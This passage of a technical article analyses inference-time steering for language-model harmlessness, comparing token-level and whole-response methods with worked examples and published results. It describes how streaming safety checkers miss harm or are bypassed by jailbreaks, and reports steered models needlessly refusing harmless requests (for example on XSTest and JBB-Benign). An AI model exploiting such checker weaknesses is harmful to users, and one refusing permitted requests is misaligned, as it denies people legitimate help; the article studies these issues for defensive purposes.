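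Rejection sampling, which is exact, needed an average of 604 steps on these openings, while VGB needed 416. This reduction is modest, given that VGB is still inexact and needs a trained value estimate. In the first test, the 10,000 completions used for training would have contained about 280 correct strings, all exact samples from the target. The main reason to use VGB is for longer responses, where the number of drafts that rejection sampling discards can grow exponentially.

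### Tests on code and ordinary text

In the next task, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, had to write a valid test case in 32 tokens for a Python function that appends an item to a list. A small network estimated the future value from the model's internal activations, and the true score again applied at the end. Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 valid test cases from each sampler with test cases from the target.

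The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for token-level steering. The difference is about twice its standard error, so VGB's gain is likely but not certain. Token-level steering was slightly closer to the target on the types of object in the lists, and the share of distinct test cases was 37% for both methods. VGB's gain on list lengths may arise because some lengths are much harder to complete correctly than others, which would bias token-level steering toward particular lengths.

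VGB also lost its advantage in producing valid test cases when the value network received the activations for only the latest token instead of their average over the response so far.

VGB can improve on masking without any training. In the last task, the same model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter e, which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. The estimate was zero once an e had appeared and otherwise α^k, where k is the number of tokens remaining and α is a constant between 0 and 1. In token-level steering, α cancels, leaving ordinary masking. In VGB, the odds of deleting a token rather than adding one are α/L(s), where L(s) is the share of next-token probability that the mask permits. With α = 0.5, the chance that a move is a deletion is one third if the mask permits every token, and 98% if it permits only 1% of the probability. VGB can therefore delete a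 half-written word where masking forces a misspelling, such as "hamburgars". Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than masking's, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

### Later work on backtracking

VGB deletes only the latest token, so to repair an early mistake it must undo everything written after it. Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026), in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, apply the method to models that fill in the positions of a text in any order, which lets the walk erase any token. Their version repaired faulty bracket strings with near-perfect accuracy and far fewer moves than the left-to-right walk. They also found that the most direct extension of VGB to such models can be exponentially slow, so they reweighted the moves according to how much of the text was filled in.

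Finding one correct answer takes less backtracking than sampling from a distribution. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) proves that the fastest search for a correct answer never has to undo more than its most recent step, given the expected number of steps to the answer from each partial solution. If an adversary can alter those numbers by even a small fixed percentage, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to succeed.

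VGB's steps must also run one after another, so extra hardware barely shortens a single walk. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves comparable guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and takes time proportional to n instead of n².

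## When token-level error matters for a harmlessness constraint

Token-level bias changes which responses a model writes, but it does not always make them more harmful. That depends on what the designer requires. Let h(y) be 1 if a response y is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let q be the distribution that the steered model samples from. Four requirements are common:

- no harmful response at all: q(y) = 0 whenever h(y) = 1
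- average harm within a budget η: E_q[h(y)] ≤ η
- every prefix likely to end harmlessly: V(s) ≥ c for every prefix s that the sampler can reach, where V(s) is the probability that the base model's completion of s is harmless
- limited divergence from a trusted safe model: KL(q‖p_safe) ≤ K

Of the four constraints, rescaling at every token can by itself violate only the limit on average harm. Under the other three, it reduces quality or variety instead, as long as the harm checker and the value estimates are accurate.

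### No harmful response at all

A harmful response has a tilt of zero, so the blocking rule gives it a probability of zero whatever the local normalisers are. The bias only changes how often each harmless response appears, as in the two-token example, where blocking chooses the riskier opening A too often.

This argument assumes that the checker detects harm in time. A checker that runs during generation sees only a prefix, which may not show whether the full response will be harmful. In an example from *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" may turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping there cuts off legitimate answers, and waiting may show the user part of a recipe. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) makes this trade-off adjustable by stopping only after k harmful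 tokens, so a larger k means fewer false alarms and more missed harm.

Current checkers refuse some sensitive but benign text and fail against some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both errors to the missing future tokens. *NExT-Guard* (2026) tested two strong streaming checkers on 300 responses in which people had marked the unsafe tokens, and found that they tended to intervene well before the first marked token. An early alarm can be correct, since the exact rule also acts early on openings that usually end in harm. But *NExT-Guard* attributes these early alarms to keywords, which indicate a response's topic rather than its future value.

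Lenin and colleagues found a related shortcut in a checker that relied on the prompt. As a result, when they tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so training did little to make it use later tokens.

Late detection does less damage if the system checks text before releasing it. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a response one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence. If the checker flags a claim, the algorithm deletes it and samples another. Both *C-SafeGen* and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. The assumption fails when a response quotes dangerous medical advice to refute it, and *C-SafeGen*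 would then delete harmless text.

Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that their algorithm samples exactly from the base model's distribution restricted to harmless responses. The two-token example, with each token as a claim, is a counterexample. The algorithm redraws only the second claim, so it keeps A 90% of the time, as blocking does. To reach the correct 67%, it would have to discard the first claim too, which would make it rejection sampling. All of the algorithm's outputs still pass the checker.

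The argument also needs a harmless continuation to exist. One nearly always does in principle, because a model can stop or decline. But the base model may give that continuation a tiny probability, and a practical sampler tries only a few candidates. If none of them passes, Einbinder and colleagues' sampler picks the one with the highest estimated value, which can violate the constraint. Kang and colleagues instead perturb the model's stored computations to get a different claim.

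Finally, the checker has to be accurate. After a second round of training to counter the prompt shortcut, HaloGuard's average F1 score on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught. If the two shares were equal, a score of 83.6 would mean missing about one harmful response in six.

Suppose a checker misses one harmful response in ten, at random, and never flags a harmless one. Sampling until a response passes then reduces each harmful response's probability, relative to the harmless ones, to a tenth of what it was. In effect, the hard constraint becomes soft, and bias now affects how much harm appears. A statistical certificate that uses the same checker doesn't help with this. Kang and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of their outputs, but they define risk as their checker's score.

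### Average harm within a budget

The distribution that meets a budget on average harm while staying closest to the base model multiplies the probability of every harmful response by the same factor, exp(−λ), and rescales. A larger λ gives less harm. In the two-token example, let the factor be one tenth. The future values are then

V(A) = 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.28 and V(B) = 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.91

and Z = 0.9 · 0.28 + 0.1 · 0.91 = 0.343. The base model is harmful 73% of the time, so the target's harm rate is 0.1 · 0.73 / 0.343, or 21.3%.

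A token-level rule that measures harm only at the end of the sequence applies the same penalty to the second token and none to the first. Its harm rate is 0.9 · (0.08/0.28) + 0.1 · (0.01/0.91), or 25.8%.

| | Starts with A | Harmful after A | Harmful after B | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 73.0% |
| Token-level rule | 90.0% | 28.6% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
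| Target | 73.5% | 28.6% | 1.1% | 21.3% |

Given the same opening, the two methods are equally safe. They differ only in how often they choose the risky opening. If a designer sets a harm-rate limit of 21.3%, tunes the penalty on the sequence-level target and then deploys the token-level rule, the harm rate will be about a fifth higher than the limit.

A rule that acts only on the last token can err only by exceeding the budget because, unlike the target, it doesn't shift probability toward safer openings. A rule with a poor value estimate can err in either direction. If it overestimates the danger of A, it stays under the budget but moves further from the base model than necessary.

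The remedy is to tune the penalty on the sampler that will be used. Here, dividing the weight of harmful responses by 13 instead of 10 lowers the token-level rule's harm rate to 21.3%. Its KL divergence from the base model is then 0.67 nats, compared with 0.58 for the target at the same harm rate. LARA, a method by Chittepu and colleagues, calibrates the penalty for the whole-response target, and they acknowledge that it is only a heuristic inside a token-level rule.

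### Every prefix likely to end harmlessly

A constraint on prefixes suits token-level steering better, because the sampler can enforce it one token at a time. Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding removes every token for which V(s, a) is below c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. As with blocking, rescaling cannot restore a removed token. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filtered model ends harmlessly with probability at least c from any prefix it reaches.

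With exact values the result is even stronger. A complete harmful response has V = 0, so any positive threshold removes it.

The drawback is that a threshold can only permit an opening or remove it. In the two-token example, no threshold gives A its target probability of 67%. A threshold of 0.2 or less permits both openings and leaves A at 90%. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.9 removes A completely, although two thirds of the base model's harmless responses start with it.

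The constraint can fail because, in practice, V is an estimate. If the estimate for A is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the filter accepts A even though only 20% of its completions are harmless.

### Staying close to a trusted model

Another way to define safety is by comparison with a trusted model. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) does this for copyright. Its safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, while the more capable "risky" model may have memorised protected books. The sampler should stay as close as possible to the risky model while diverging from the safe one by at most K.

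Splitting this budget over tokens is sound because KL divergence adds up along a response:

KL(q‖p_safe) = Σ E_q[ KL( q(· | s) ‖ p_safe(· | s) ) ], summed over token positions

If the sampler uses at most k at each of n positions, it uses at most n · k in total. At each position, the best distribution within the limit is a weighted product of the two models' next-token probabilities, and a one-dimensional search finds the weights.

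The token-level rule sacrifices usefulness. The best whole-response distribution is also a weighted product of the two models, but the token-level product ignores how well their continuations overlap. The rule also has to set how much of its budget to use before it is clear where the budget will matter. A fixed allowance is wasted wherever the models agree, so He and colleagues carry unused budget forward. In their tests, this gave a better trade-off than either a fixed allowance or a lump sum that the sampler could use all at once. They also reduce the initial budget if the prompt looks memorised, since copying tends to start early in a response.

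With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, the best settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying scored 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0. The strongest competing method scored 0.44 and 3.77.

How much protection a budget guarantees depends on how unlikely the unwanted text is under the safe model. For any event E, a divergence of at most K implies

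q(E) ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p_safe(E))

The tested budgets ran from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or from 20 to 4,000 nats in total. If the safe model gives a particular 100-token passage an average probability of 5% per token, the logarithm of the passage's probability is about −300, and a budget of 20 nats keeps the chance of copying it below 7%. A budget of 4,000 nats doesn't guarantee any limit on that chance, even if copying falls in practice.

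Ordinary harm is much harder to limit this way, because no safe model makes it astronomically unlikely. If the safe model writes a harmful response once in 1,000 times, keeping the steered model's rate below one in 100 requires a budget of at most 0.014 nats for the entire response.

### The base model's chance of harm limits the bias

Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives response y to a given prompt, and let H be the total probability of its harmful responses. The harmless-only target gives each harmless response probability p(y)/(1 − H) and each harmful response probability zero. The total variation distance between the base model and the target is H, because the target moves that much probability from harmful responses to harmless ones.

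H also limits the bias of the blocking rule. The rule gives each harmless response the probability p(y)/W(y). Since W(y) is never more than 1, this is at least p(y), and so is the target's probability. The two distributions therefore share at least the base model's harmless probability, 1 − H, and the total variation distance between them is at most H. (As before, this assumes that the rule never reaches a prefix with no permitted next token.)

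In the two-token example, the distance is 0.233, well below the limit of 0.73. But the bias can come close to the limit. In the earlier grammar, where 17 of 32 strings are valid, the invalid share is 0.469 and the masked distribution is 0.441 from the target.

So bias can matter most on prompts where the base model is likely to cause harm. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions and found that it responded harmfully 85.4% of the time before safety training and 2.1% afterwards. Blocking could therefore be far from the target before that training, but afterwards the average distance over these prompts is at most 0.021. In the tests by Einbinder and colleagues, the unsteered models gave harmless responses 84%, 76% and 86% of the time on three datasets, so a perfect blocking rule would have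 an average bias of at most 0.16, 0.24 and 0.14.

A token-level approximation can be close to its sequence-level target in total variation distance and still have a large relative error in the harm rate. Suppose that 1% of a model's openings always lead to harm and the rest never do. A tenfold penalty on harmful sequences should reduce the harm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. A rule that applies the penalty only at the end leaves the rate at 1%, because every continuation of a bad opening gets the same penalty and rescaling cancels it. The total variation distance is only 0.009, but the harm rate is about ten times what was intended.

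### Rare harms

Such relative errors matter because people use models heavily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages per day. At that volume, a harm with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. Ordinary testing usually misses harms this rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

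To steer away from a rare harm before it appears, a sampler must identify which prefixes make the harm more likely, and doing this by plain sampling is slow. Liu and colleagues put the number of samples needed to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵ at around a million.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. About 500 samples are enough for a probability near 10⁻⁴. That is practical for auditing a prompt but not for choosing tokens, because with ten candidates at each of 100 positions, 500 samples per candidate would mean generating 500,000 continuations to write one response.

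Scoring the unfinished text takes much less computation, but the score may be uninformative at the start. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of a toxic story by periodically shifting samples toward partial stories that seemed more likely to turn toxic. For one story opening, the probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. When a toxicity classifier's score for the unfinished text guided the search, the method was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. When they used the model's internal activations early on and switched to the classifier later, it was up to 2.16 times as efficient. The activations seem to carry information about the ending before the text does.

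### Safety decided in the first few tokens

Much of the difference between a safe and an unsafe response may arise at the start, before a rule triggered by visible harm has any effect. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models at each token of harmful answers and found that the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

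Starting a response with a short refusal was also enough to make base models mostly safe. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the base Llama-2-7B model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harm rate on the 330 instructions fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

The future value is about 0.98 after this refusal and 0.31 before any text. If we treat the instructions as a single prompt, we can roughly estimate that the exact rule makes the refusal 3.1 times as likely as the base model does. For Gemma-7B the factor is about 6.8. Blocking doesn't change the probability of the refusal, and the decoder then has to find harmless endings for responses that have already begun to comply.

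Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers an explanation for the early concentration. Young tracks the expected harm of a response as it grows and defines the harm information of a position as the average squared change its token causes in that expected harm. Summed over all positions, harm information equals the variance of harm. Young calls the point where harm is settled the harm horizon. Tokens past it don't change the expected harm, and training to reduce harm gives them no signal.

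The same quantity measures how much a token-level rule loses by ignoring a position. In the two-token example, the expected harm starts at 0.73 and moves to 0.8 after A or 0.1 after B. The first token's harm information is 0.044 and the second's is 0.153, for a total of 0.197. For a small λ, the target lowers the harm rate by about λ · 0.197, while a rule that steers only the second token lowers it by about λ · 0.153, or 78% as much. That rule would not lower the harm rate at all if the first token alone determined whether the response was harmful.

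Spending most of the computation for future values on the first few tokens, as this suggests, would miss harm that develops later. Lenin and colleagues describe a case in which a benign question about pesticide toxicity leads, several paragraphs in, to instructions for making the poison.

Newer training methods also change the pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high well beyond the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change concentrated at a few positions, but moves it from the refusal phrase to an assessment and decision that the model writes before it replies.

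## Harmlessness experiments with token-level and whole-response methods

No harmlessness experiment seems to have isolated how much harm token-level bias causes. Such an experiment would keep the base model, the harm score and the target fixed, and change only whether the sampler rescales at every token or over whole responses. Existing experiments compare complete methods, which also differ in their targets, scores and amount of computation. They show how well steering works in practice, and in one case the numbers make bias an unlikely explanation for the result.

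### A penalty on harm, calibrated in advance

LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, uses a reward model r(y) for helpfulness and a cost model h(y) for harm. The designer sets a budget η for the average harm score. LARA then looks for the penalty λ that makes the tilt exp((r(y) − λ·h(y))/β) meet this budget, by minimising

g(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_p[ exp((r(y) − λ·h(y))/β) ] ] + λ·η

where E_x averages over prompts and E_p over the base model's responses to each prompt. The slope of g at λ is η minus the target's average harm at that penalty. A larger penalty never raises the target's average harm, so the slope never falls and g is convex. Its minimum is where average harm equals the budget, or at λ = 0 if the target meets the budget without a penalty. A binary search finds it.

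The two-token example has equal rewards, β = 1, a harm score of 1 for harmful responses and a harm budget of 10%. A penalty of 2 gives the target a harm rate of 26.8%, a penalty of 4 gives 4.7%, and a penalty of 3 gives 11.9%. The search ends at a penalty of 3.19, where the harm rate is 10%.

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the penalty λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 base-model responses each. They could reuse these responses for every λ, because changing λ only changes the responses' weights. They repeated the search for λ on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which took about two minutes, and chose a value near the top of the resulting range as a safety margin.

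The calibration is exact, apart from sampling error, only for the whole-response target, because the same reweighting turns averages under the base model into averages under that target, not under a token-level rule. In the example, a rule that penalises harm only at the second token has a harm rate of 12.8% at λ = 3.19, instead of 10%.

Best-of-N doesn't sample exactly from the tilt either, but it came close to the budget in a test with Llama-3.2-3B. Lower scores mean less harm:

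| Harm budget | Calibrated penalty | Average harm score with Best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |

Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated penalty, 0.605, as the smallest that meets the budget, but it appears somewhat larger than necessary. Interpolation between the table's rows suggests that Best-of-20 would reach −4.00 at a penalty of about 0.4. The gap may be due to the safety margin, the difference between Best-of-20 and the tilt, or both.

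### Best-of-N against token-level rules

The main comparison used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B as base models, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. For Llama, the test used 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, and two public 7-billion-parameter models scored the responses.

Best-of-20 with the calibrated penalty had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the weights unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that uses safety labels, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model on the same constrained objective, did best overall. Without a penalty, Best-of-20 gave very harmful responses. Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 2 reduced helpfulness and did little to improve safety.

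The token-level methods ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q were all more harmless than the unsteered model but less helpful. CD-Q was the most harmless of the three.

GPT-4o-mini, as a second judge, gave broadly similar rankings but rated Best-of-20 about the same at every penalty. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the two dedicated scorers, so it was probably rating something closer to overall quality.

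At least three differences other than token-level bias could explain Best-of-N's lead. First, the methods use computation differently. For a 100-token answer, Best-of-20 generates about 2,000 tokens and scores 20 complete responses, while ARGS generates 100 tokens and scores about 5,000 unfinished responses, because it considers 50 candidates per token. Second, Best-of-20 applies the reward model to complete responses, as in training, while ARGS applies it to prefixes, where Rashid and colleagues found it no more accurate than chance. Third, the strength of steering differs. Best-of-20 can diverge from the base model by at most 2.05 nats, while the token-level methods used a fixed weight of 2 with no such limit.

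The low helpfulness of the token-level methods suggests that bad prefix scores or excessive steering played a large part in their results. With no harm penalty, sampling exactly from the reward-tilted distribution can't lower the average reward below the base model's, at least as measured by the reward model used for steering.

### How often a value filter interferes needlessly

Einbinder and colleagues removed one of these differences by giving every method they compared the same value estimate. Their value-filtered decoding, the rule with a threshold c described earlier, is meant to reduce harm without changing responses that would have been harmless anyway.

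Exact future values make it possible to bound how often the filter changes such a response. Among the base model's responses that end harmlessly, the average odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, stay constant from one token to the next. In the two-token example, two thirds of harmless responses start with A, where the odds are 4, and one third start with B, where they are 1/9. The average is 2.70, which equals the odds before the first token, 0.73/0.27.

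By a standard result called Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that behaves this way reaches k times its starting value with probability at most 1/k. If the base model answers a prompt harmlessly with probability P, then

P(filter interferes | harmless response) ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − P)/P

If c = 0.1 and P = 0.9, the odds of harm start at 1/9 and must rise 81-fold, to 9, before the filter acts. The filter therefore interferes with at most 1/81, or 1.2%, of harmless responses.

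The bound weakens quickly on riskier prompts. At P = 0.5, the same threshold could affect up to 11% of harmless responses. The bound can also be nearly tight. In the two-token example, a threshold just above 0.2 gives a bound of 68%, and the filter interferes with all harmless responses that start with A, which make up 67% of harmless responses.

The proof no longer holds when the value is estimated, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They take base-model responses labelled harmless, record the lowest estimated value each one reaches, and choose the threshold so that only a target share of these values fall below it. If new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, this controls the average rate of needless interventions for any estimator, but it doesn't limit harm.

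### What the filter achieved

The value estimate came from a small network that takes the base model's internal activations as input. The network was trained on 5,000 prompts with 16 to 24 responses each, labelled by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also judged the final tests. Llama's safety labels matched the researchers' labels on 91.4% of 280 examples.

The table shows results on two prompt sets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, on which the unsteered model was harmless 84% and 86% of the time, respectively. The first column is the target rate of needless interventions, and "unchanged" is the share of all responses that the filter did not alter.

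| Target rate | HH-RLHF: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

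Safety did not measurably improve when needless interventions were held to 5%. It clearly improved on both sets only when more than half of the responses were changed. The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret because the judge counted every refusal as unhelpful, even when the user had asked for help with a crime.

The baselines were ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS. Controlled decoding multiplies token probabilities by exp(w · V), and CARDS accepts or rejects tokens against a rising threshold. At a given level of harmlessness, value-filtered decoding stayed closer to the base model's responses than any of the baselines did. Its balance of helpfulness and harmlessness was similar or somewhat better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

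Because all these methods shared a value estimate, the comparison gives evidence about how to use one. But they are all token-level rules, and none is designed for the harmless-only target. The natural addition would be FUDGE's rule, which multiplies token probabilities by V itself and is exact for that target when V is exact.

FUDGE's rule would also require more accurate probabilities than a filter does. Over the first quarter of a response, the network already separated safe from unsafe endings with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.95 on all three datasets (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the position in the response. A filter with a threshold set from data can work despite these errors as long as the ranking is right, but FUDGE's rule multiplies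 by V, so the errors carry over into the token probabilities.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which uses Ling-3.0-flash as the base model, also found that a safety score from a model's internal activations predicted how safe the continuations of a prefix would be. It then tested whether the score can identify risky branches early enough to prune them.

### Sensitivity to errors in the value

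Einbinder and colleagues also compared how errors in V affect a single step. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, the errors shift the exponentially reweighted next-token distribution by at most tanh(wδ/2) in total variation distance. With δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.10 at w = 2 and 0.46 at w = 10.

A filter changes only if some token's true value lies within δ of the threshold, but if many tokens do, the change can be large. Suppose 50% of the base probability is on tokens well above the threshold and 30% is on tokens just above it. If the estimate is slightly too low for the second group, the filter removes it, which moves the distribution by 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38.

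To test this in practice, they added random noise to the value estimates. The filter was more harmless than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, and they conclude that it is more robust. But the filter was already ahead without noise. At the highest noise level, its harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 93.5% to 87.5%, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%. Averaged over the three datasets, the filter lost 2.7 percentage points and controlled decoding lost 1.0. Each measurement had a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

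Controlled decoding also had only a weak effect for the noise to degrade in this test, because it ran at w = 0.2. At that setting, the safest possible token gains a factor of only 1.22 over the most dangerous one. The noise test therefore supports the filter as the more effective method at the chosen settings, but it provides little evidence about robustness at equal strength.

### Mixing in a safer model

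ALIGNBEAM, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), takes the opening of a response from a small safety-trained model, called the anchor, and needs no value estimate. It builds on SafeDecoding, which *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes as combining the next-token probabilities of a model and a copy of it fine-tuned for safety. ALIGNBEAM also works when the two models have different vocabularies, because it converts each of the anchor's 50 most likely tokens to text and then to the other model's tokens.

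For the first six tokens, the method averages the two models' probabilities with equal weight. It starts three responses from the three most likely first tokens and extends each greedily to six tokens. The original model then finishes each response alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

Chawla and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them specialised for medicine, finance or mathematics, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the anchor. The mathematics model needed 20 mixed tokens, because with six it would refuse and then comply. Average refusal of harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on both a mathematics test and a medical test.

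These rates count responses that contain one of 22 stock phrases, such as "I cannot". When a trained classifier judged the responses instead, the share of AdvBench responses without harmful content rose from 66.5% to 97.2%. This gain is smaller than the one measured by stock phrases because unaligned models often answer with gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

On WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts disguise the request, the average refusal rate rose only slightly, from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small effect to harmful content that appears after the mixed tokens.

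For Llama-3.1-8B, they also compared ALIGNBEAM with simpler defences. The first three columns of refusal rates are for harmful requests and the last two for harmless ones:

| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed refusal as the opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
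| LlamaGuard, a filter on responses | 99.4% | 98.2% | 83.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| ALIGNBEAM | 94.4% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

ALIGNBEAM did about as well as starting every response with the same refusal. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that the first few tokens largely determine how safe a response is.

### Are needless refusals a form of bias?

The most striking side effect was on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, where the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Some of the added refusals are probably appropriate, because XSTest also contains prompts that a model should refuse and the rate appears to cover all 450 prompts. The 40.0% figure is also unstable, since a separate run with the same stated settings gave 24.4%. JBB-Benign and OR-Bench-Hard contain only harmless requests, so the rises in the table, from 10% to 26% and from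 11% to 22%, are clearer evidence of exaggerated caution.

Token-level bias toward the harmless-only target is unlikely to have caused the 16-point rise in the refusal rate on JBB-Benign. That target is at distance H from the base model, where H is the base model's probability of a harmful response, and the blocking rule is no further away. If the base model answers a harmless question harmfully 1% of the time, neither can raise the refusal rate by more than one percentage point. For bias to explain the rise, the base model would have to answer the JBB-Benign questions harmfully at least 16% of the time, or the checker would have to misclassify harmless answers as harmful.

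The more natural explanation is that ALIGNBEAM imitates a different target, a cautious model that itself refuses some harmless requests. Chawla and colleagues also attribute the needless refusals to this model, the anchor. But when they replaced it with a version of the same model that had no safety training, refusals on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, while those on OR-Bench-Hard rose slightly, from 22.3% to 25.4%. Some of the needless refusals must therefore have another cause, perhaps the judge selecting the safest-looking response.

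Token-level mixing could still contribute to ALIGNBEAM's 26% refusal rate on JBB-Benign. If the target were an equal average of the two models over whole responses, its refusal rate would be the average of theirs. The anchor would then have to refuse 42% of harmless requests on its own to produce the 26% rate. If it refuses fewer, the way ALIGNBEAM chooses tokens must add the rest.

Greedy selection could easily do so. Suppose the anchor opens with a refusal 60% of the time, while the original model never does and spreads its probability over many other openings. Averaging the two gives the refusal a probability of 30%, which may still make it the most likely opening, and a greedy sampler would then choose it every time. Running the anchor alone on the harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison of methods doesn't include it.

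### Searching for a response within a harm budget

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) set a harm budget for each response instead of for the average. Their method, InferenceGuard, adds up a harm score as the response grows and assigns infinite cost to any response that exceeds the budget. They prove that an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive probability of a violation would make the expected cost infinite.

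The theorem is about the optimal policy, which InferenceGuard only approximates. The method samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and repeats. If no continuation is acceptable, it samples again while avoiding the tokens that failed. A trained network can be added to predict whether a partial response will finish within the budget.

Ji and colleagues tested the search method on PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which does. A response counts as "safe" if it is within the budget according to the cost model that also guided the search. For Best-of-N, "harm penalty" means choosing the response with the highest reward minus a multiple of harm, and "hard budget" means choosing the highest-reward response within the budget.

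| Method | Alpaca: safe | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: safe | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| ARGS with harm penalty | 75.8% | 3.21 | 111 | 81.0% | 2.26 | 127 |
| Best-of-200, harm penalty | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Best-of-200, hard budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| InferenceGuard with trained network | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

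On Alpaca, the token-level method was safe more often than Best-of-200, the reverse of what one might expect from LARA's results. But its reward was far below the unsteered model's. Ji and colleagues explain that most of its answers were very short, and some of their examples are barely grammatical. Very short answers can satisfy a harm budget because they contain little that could be harmful.

The Best-of-N results show where whole-response sampling becomes impractical. With the hard budget, Best-of-N should fail only when every draft exceeds the budget. Even with 500 drafts, it was safe on only 65.7% of prompts. Alpaca's chance of writing an acceptable response was therefore probably below 1% on the remaining third, although it averaged 29.5% over all prompts. Rejection sampling would take hundreds of drafts on these prompts. H is also close to 1 on them, so the earlier limit on the bias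 of blocking is almost uninformative there.

InferenceGuard did much better on these prompts by discarding bad continuations every 32 tokens. But it searches for a good response rather than sampling from a stated target, so we can't tell from its results how much of the improvement came from removing bias.

### Sampling harmful responses on purpose

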